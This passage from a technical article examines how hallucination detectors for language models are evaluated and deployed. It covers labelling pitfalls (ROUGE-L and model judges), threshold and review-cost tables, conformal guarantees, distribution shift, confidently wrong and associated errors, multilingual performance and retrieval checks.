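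3. Put related questions in the same fold. This covers repeated answers to one question, paraphrases, and questions about the same document.
4. Train the probe within the training folds and add its output as one further score.
5. Calculate the gain on the held-out answers, and get an interval by resampling whole groups of related questions.
6. Repeat the comparison on a dataset that neither detector saw in training.

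It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra work. In a strict check, Li, Ma and Wang required the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.02, and only Llama's multiple-choice results passed.

Detecting a small gain requires many labeled questions. With 1,750 questions and 318 errors, the interval for Qwen's multiple-choice gain was about 0.01 either side of the estimate. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. With 200 questions, the interval would be about 0.03 either side, so a true gain of 0.029 could easily look like zero.

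Step 1 uses the developer's own model because published rankings may not apply to it. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that detectors ranked differently across families of small models, and advises retesting the choice of detector on the model in use. The last step matters because probes often fail on unfamiliar questions. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that all the methods they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data.

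### Labels based on word overlap

Every AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% automated the labelling. Only 23% of those checked the labels against human judgement.

A common automatic method is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into a score. Many papers label an answer as hallucinated if its score is below a threshold such as 0.3.

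*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives examples of how this fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence that correctly gave 1813. The reference is "1813", so the shared sequence is one word long, which is 1/12 of the answer and all of the reference. The harmonic mean of these fractions is 0.15, so the correct answer is marked as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and passes.

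With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores at most $2/(n+1)$, so any answer of six words or more falls below 0.3. A detector can then score well just by measuring length. Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
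|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity performs better than semantic entropy with one set of labels and much worse with the other. The paper says perplexity's AUROC falls by 45.9%, but it calculates this by dividing the drop of 0.268 by the lower AUROC. Relative to the original AUROC, the fall is 31%.

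The inflation was much smaller when answers were short. When Llama-3.1-8B was given five example answers to imitate, perplexity's average AUROC was 0.78 with both word-overlap and GPT-4o-mini labels, and semantic entropy's was slightly higher with GPT-4o-mini labels. The use of word overlap therefore casts most doubt on older results from models that answer in full sentences when the references are only a word or two long, but it doesn't invalidate every older result.

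Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini's and 0.14 with ROUGE-L's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper describes choosing answers on which the two methods conflicted, which would exaggerate ROUGE-L's failures. But it also reports that each method caught 95.7% of the errors, so the two must have agreed on some answers, and it's unclear how much the selection affected the result.

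### Labels assigned by a model

Using a language model as the judge avoids the worst of these problems, but its labels depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human labels on 900 answers. One prompt told the judge to treat anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination. Another told it to penalize an answer only if it contradicted the reference or made a false claim.

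With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinated, largely because correct answers often included true details that the short reference answers lacked. With the other prompt, its kappa was 0.62 to 0.78, close to the 0.81 between two human annotators. The wording affected Claude Opus 4.7 less. Its kappa was 0.69 to 0.74 with the stricter prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 with the other.

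The effect of labelling errors on AUROC depends on whether they are random. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With both shares at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.92 appears as 0.84, while 0.69 appears as 0.65. Random errors therefore lower the best detectors' scores most and shrink the differences between detectors. A true conditional gain of 0.039 would appear as 0.031.

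Ilia and Aziz saw a similar pattern with real judges. On TriviaQA answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence the model stated in words was the best of seven scores, with an AUROC of 0.92 against human labels. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 when relatively accurate judges supplied the labels, while that of semantic entropy fell by 0.03 from 0.76. With less accurate judges, stated confidence dropped from first place to about fourth.

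Labelling errors that aren't random can raise AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves that AUROC is biased when the detector's score and the labelling errors share a cause, such as answer length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that labels from a language model make detectors built on language models look better than they are.

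A trained probe is especially vulnerable to this problem because it can learn the judge's systematic errors. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A probe trained on GPT-5-mini's labels could raise its AUROC by recognising hedged answers. Including the answer's text in the baseline lets the output-only detector learn the same pattern, which should keep some of this false improvement out of the conditional gain.

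The best safeguard is to label a sample by hand. Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 answers per dataset and model were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. They also found that judges with similar accuracy could rank detectors quite differently, so a developer should check how often the judge's labels agree with the hand labels and also calculate the detectors' AUROCs with each set.

A quicker check is to compare the model's accuracy under the automatic labels with published figures. *Does the Ranking Hold?* recommends this after one of its own labelling methods failed. In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when ROUGE-L labelled the answers and 39.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. That gap is large enough to reveal the labelling problem before any detector is tested.

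## Setting the alarm threshold and knowing which errors get through

A detector in use has a single threshold, and a developer can't tell from its AUROC how many errors it catches there. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and at the chosen threshold the detector catches 40% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 475 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so only 30% of the 675 answers that reviewers check are wrong. Of the 9,325 answers that pass, 300 are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.2%.

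The same detector, with the same AUROC, gives different results when the model makes more or fewer errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, it raises 495 false alarms and 40 real ones, so about 7% of alarms are real. If 2,000 are wrong, two thirds of the alarms are real, but 14% of the answers that pass are wrong.

### What AUROC leaves out

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports each detector's AUROC and the share of errors it caught at a 10% false-positive rate. The table shows these results for two individual scores and for a detector that combines four.

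| Detector | TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B: AUROC | Errors caught | CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.928 | 81% | 0.833 | 51% |
| Lexical similarity | 0.867 | 30% | 0.899 | 68% |
| Four scores combined | 0.951 | 86% | 0.905 | 65% |

On TriviaQA, lexical similarity's AUROC is only 0.06 below semantic entropy's, but it catches 30% of the errors, while semantic entropy catches 81%. On CoQA, the combined detector has a higher AUROC than lexical similarity but catches slightly fewer errors.

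These AUROCs are unusually high, probably because of the labels. The team sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if three or more failed a word-overlap test. Like those of Sun and colleagues, these labels favour any score that measures disagreement.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much a review and a missed error each cost. Suppose a review costs \$2 and an error that reaches a user costs \$50. The first row of this table shows the detector from the opening example, and the other rows show how it might perform at lower thresholds.

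| False-positive rate | Errors caught | Alarms | Real alarms | Error rate among passed answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 675 | 30% | 3.2% | \$16,350 |
| 10% | 55% | 1,225 | 22% | 2.6% | \$13,700 |
| 20% | 65% | 2,225 | 15% | 2.3% | \$13,200 |
| 30% | 72% | 3,210 | 11% | 2.1% | \$13,420 |

Reviewing nothing would cost \$25,000, and reviewing everything would cost \$20,000. The cheapest option in the table has a 20% false-positive rate, even though 85% of its alarms are false.

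Reviewing an answer is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, here 2/50, or 4%. Going from the second row to the third adds 1,000 alarms, of which 50 (5%) are real, so the extra reviews are worthwhile. Going from the third row to the fourth adds 985 alarms, of which only 35 (3.6%) are real, so those reviews cost more than they save. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, the break-even point rises to 5%.

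Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers instead. If they can check 675 of every 10,000 answers, the threshold is the score that 6.75% of recent answers exceed. They can set this threshold without labels, but they still need labelled answers to learn how many errors it catches.

When many answers have the same score, there are fewer thresholds to choose from. Suppose the ten samples agree for 88% of right answers. Discrete semantic entropy gives all of those answers a score of zero, so a developer can set the false-positive rate in small steps up to 12%, or at 100%, but nowhere in between. To catch more errors than a 12% rate allows, the developer has to add another signal.

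A threshold that meets its target on labelled answers may miss it later. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) suggests this may happen because the new questions differ from the labelled ones or because the score is sensitive to the choice of threshold.

A new model also needs a new threshold. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of the first answer token in wrong answers by Mistral-7B. It was at least 0.5 in about 20% of them. For the instruction-tuned version, it was at least 0.9 in about 20%, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss more of that version's errors. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because it reduces the entropy of the samples and therefore the number of alarms. A new task can change the typical score of a right answer just as much.

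### Guarantees from ranking a score

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate by ranking each new score among scores from labelled answers. In its best-known form, conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The version for alarms starts with $n$ answers that a judge has labelled right. For a new answer with risk score $t$, the detector computes a conformal p-value:

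$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of labelled answers scoring } t \text{ or more}}{1 + n}$$

If 19 of 999 correct answers score at least as high as a new answer, the new answer's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. A detector with a target false-alarm rate of 5% flags every answer with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

The guarantee holds if a new right answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it falls in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. This is true of any score, even a random number. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, not misses, so a random score would meet it while flagging just 5% of the wrong answers, the same share as of the right ones.

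The 5% is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. With 199 right answers, the true false-positive rate of a particular threshold will usually be between about 2% and 8%, and with 999, between about 4% and 6%.

A developer can instead limit misses by calibrating on wrong answers. To catch 90% of errors, the developer sets the threshold so that 90% of those wrong answers score at or above it. This fails with semantic entropy if more than a tenth of the errors have unanimous samples. Those errors score zero, so the threshold falls to zero and the detector has to flag every answer. On the datasets of Pawar and colleagues, at least 39% of errors had unanimous samples.

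### Guarantees for several scores

Flagging an answer whenever any one of several scores looks suspicious raises the false-positive rate. Four independent tests at 10% each would together flag 34% of right answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli correct for this with a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. They sort the p-values of the $K$ scores from lowest to highest and flag the answer if, for any position $j$,

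$$p_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate and $\epsilon$ is a margin that allows for a limited number of labelled answers. With four scores, a 10% target and no margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The detector flags an answer with p-values of 0.020, 0.023, 0.20 and 0.40 because the second p-value is below the second limit, even though the first is above the first limit.

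By the paper's formula, the guarantee needs roughly 4,000 answers labelled as right for four scores, a 10% target for the false-positive rate, a margin of 0.5 and 90% confidence. The main experiments used 1,000, which the team acknowledges is too few. The team instead adjusted the cutoff by experiment until the false-positive rate was 10%, so the results don't test the guarantee.

In these results, combining scores protected against choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity caught the most errors on CoQA for two of the four models and the fewest on TriviaQA for all four. The combined detector was never more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best single score. But all four scores measure disagreement among the same 20 samples, so combining them can't expose an error that the model repeats in every sample.

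### Guarantees from token entropies

Villani and colleagues present their Calibrated Entropy Score as a hypothesis test, which flags an answer if its token entropies are unlikely to come from the distribution for right answers. They prove that

$$\text{false-positive rate} \leq \exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\mu_0$ is the average token entropy in right answers, $\mu$ is the higher average that triggers an alarm, and $d$ is the number of candidate tokens. The bound shrinks quickly as answers get longer, but it gives little assurance for short ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\mu$ set 0.5 nats above $\mu_0$, the bound is 83% for a 50-token answer and 40% for a 256-token answer, the longest the experiments allowed. Reaching 5% takes about 830 tokens, or 54 if the detector computes entropy from only the top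 20 candidates. The true rate may be far below the bound.

The proof also assumes that the token entropies within an answer are independent draws from one distribution. This can't hold exactly, as Villani and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that splits "Marseille" into three tokens may have high entropy on the first and almost none on the other two. A developer also still has to recalibrate the score for a new model or task. Villani and colleagues describe it as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, but in their experiments each of the 80 combinations of model and dataset had its own reference distribution.

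The guarantee against false alarms doesn't mean the test catches many errors. Even at the entropy level that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the share of tokens below that level typically differed by only 10 percentage points between the two.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees fail if correct answers in use stop resembling those in the calibration set. Suppose a bank calibrates its detector on short questions about account balances, and customers then start asking it to explain fees. Correct explanations vary more than correct balances, so the false-positive rate could rise from 5% to 20%. A shift towards yes-or-no questions could instead make the detector raise fewer alarms and miss more errors without anyone noticing.

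A rise in the model's error rate doesn't by itself break a false-alarm guarantee, because the calibration set contains only right answers, but more errors will get through.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also calibrated their detector on a mixture of TriviaQA and CoQA, and its performance improved slightly in most cases. This isn't evidence that the guarantee holds under a shift, because they again adjusted the cutoff by experiment. Research on image classifiers suggests that shifts do serious harm. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that a classifier's confidence became worse at separating easy images from hard ones as the images were more heavily corrupted. It recommends combining abstention with a method for detecting shifts.

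A simple check is to track the share of answers that the detector flags. If it usually flags 6.75% and the figure jumps to 12%, either the questions or the model has probably changed. Errors can still get through when the share is steady, so reviewers should also check a random sample of answers that passed. Finding 13 errors in a sample of 400 would put the error rate among passed answers between about 1.7% and 5.5%.

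### Wrong answers given with high certainty

Some errors pass at any reasonable threshold. Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly. They chose trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put each one in a distracting context, either a child asking for help with a school project or a conversation between two students with deliberate spelling mistakes. The model then got some of them wrong.

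The team measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers from Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version still counted as certain. Results were similar for Llama and Gemma models, and certainty on wrong answers was at least as high for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma as for the 9-billion-parameter one.

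The overlap between the two contexts is better evidence that such errors are a distinct kind than these percentages alone, because any imperfect score misses some errors even at its best threshold. Among TriviaQA questions on which Llama made a high-probability error in at least one context, 27% produced such an error in both, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figures were 17% and 2.7%.

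The percentages don't show how common these errors are in normal use, because they apply only to questions that the model could answer, and the contexts were chosen to provoke mistakes. They do suggest asking the question again without its context, which might produce the right answer and reveal the conflict, whereas resampling the same prompt repeats the distraction.

### Errors built on familiar associations

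Hidden states have a related weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject, not whether the answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that association to say correctly that he taught there, but also to say wrongly that he was born there.

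The team tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved. If the probabilities moved more than the average for right answers, the team classed the error as associated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

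Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on Llama's other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on its associated errors. Refusal training was also less effective for associated errors. A model trained to refuse questions that led to other errors refused 82% of them, while one trained on questions that led to associated errors refused only 33%.

A test on the whole set would hide most of this weakness. Associated errors are 16% of Llama's errors, so taking the midpoint of each range gives an overall AUROC of about 0.85. But associated errors make up 29% of errors in the group of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% in the group with the fewest. A detector tested on obscure subjects could therefore do worse on the subjects that users ask about most.

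The result follows partly from the definition, which selects errors in which the model relies on the subject as heavily as it does in right answers. The team also disturbed the hidden states directly, a more independent test, and found the same similarity. But the finding doesn't cover every error that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues' probes detected many consistent errors when they had labelled answers from the same dataset.

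### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in Qwen3 models, using a Claude model with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers that contained both kinds, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 50% of the time after another unsupported one and 29% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, the rates were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but their error rate rose more, in relative terms, after an unsupported claim.

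Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for each unsupported claim, using 25 new answers to the same prompt. A small entailment model labeled each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy of the three labels' shares.

| Model | First unsupported claim in a run | Unsupported claims that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
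| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Later claims in a run scored 28% to 34% lower than first claims, and there were almost four times as many of them (10,900 compared with 2,858). A threshold just low enough to flag the first claim in a run will often miss the rest.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model becomes confident again once it has committed to a false claim. Another possible explanation is that the score can be just as low when fresh answers don't mention a claim as when they support it. A fresh answer may never mention the claim, particularly if the claim elaborates on an earlier invention. If 24 of the 25 answers don't mention a claim and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17, the same as if the 24 had supported it. SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant counts any lack of support as risk, so it would score the claim near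 1 if 24 answers didn't mention it and near 0 if they supported it. Chakrabarti's paper describes an implementation of that variant but reports no results for it. The question-writing procedure of Farquhar and colleagues also avoids much of the problem, because it asks the model about each claim directly.

The table covers only unsupported claims. If the entropy of supported claims falls just as much later in an answer, a detector could still rank the claims correctly. The labels also come from a single automatic verifier that no human checked. A developer could still make use of the runs by having the detector apply a lower threshold to the next few claims after it flags one.

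### Answers in other languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the models' internal activations in each language fell much less, by about 0.09 from 0.79. Based on the paper's ratios, AUROC changed by about 0.07 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.12 for semantic entropy. The detectors' performance dropped more on multiple-choice exam questions. In Bengali, the classifier's AUROC fell by 18% in science and 22% in the humanities, while the models' accuracy fell by 31% and 36%.

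Even if AUROC stays stable, many of the answers a detector passes can be wrong when the model's accuracy is low. If the detector from the opening example kept its 5% false-positive rate and still caught 40% of errors, but the model answered only 26% of questions correctly, 64% of the answers that passed would be wrong.

Classifiers trained only on English did badly in other languages. The version that used attention outputs had an average AUROC on the capitals questions of 0.80 in English and about 35% lower in Urdu, or roughly 0.52. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu score to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a classifier trained on Urdu alone. A developer who serves several languages therefore needs labelled answers in each of them.

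GPT-4o-mini translated the questions, and native or intermediate speakers judged about 90% of a sample of the translations correct. The team marked an answer right only if it contained the reference text, so a different spelling of a name could count as a hallucination. Translation errors and this strict matching may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

### Checking against an outside source

Retrieval can catch errors that the model's own signals miss, because a document's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Chakrabarti concludes that black-box detectors need an outside reference that takes few resources to consult, but doesn't test one. Retrieval seems particularly well suited to associated errors, since they occur mostly on well-known subjects, which encyclopedias cover best. Sources are harder to find for obscure subjects, but more of the errors there can be detected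 from the model's hidden states.

An outside check also raises false alarms. MiniCheck, the document checker in Singh and colleagues' tests, had a balanced accuracy of 75%. Suppose a checker catches 75% of errors, passes 75% of right answers, and finds a source for 60% of the 9,325 answers that passed the first detector. It would catch 135 of the remaining 300 errors and add about 1,350 false alarms. At \$2 a review and \$50 an error, the check still saves money but triples the number of answers to review. A more accurate checker would flag fewer answers, and a team with few reviewers could check only the answers where a mistake would be especially costly.

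### Evidence from real use

Several finance and health care companies, including JPMorganChase, BNY and CVS Health, study these detectors. Their experiments measure AUROC and similar scores on fixed sets of questions, not results with customers or patients. The JPMorganChase paper warns that relying too much on an automatic detector could create false confidence.

Such experiments can't show how many alarms reviewers would confirm, how long each review would take, whether fewer wrong answers would reach users, or how people would react to the alarms. If 70% of alarms are false, as in the opening example, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking closely, and the detector would then prevent fewer errors than its catch rate suggests.

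A company can measure most of this before launch by running the detector silently on real traffic. Reviewers label all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, in mixed order and without knowing which were flagged, so that the detector's verdict doesn't influence them. The labels give the share of alarms that are real and the error rate among passed answers. After launch, the company can keep labelling a random sample and compare the errors users report with the answers the detector passed.
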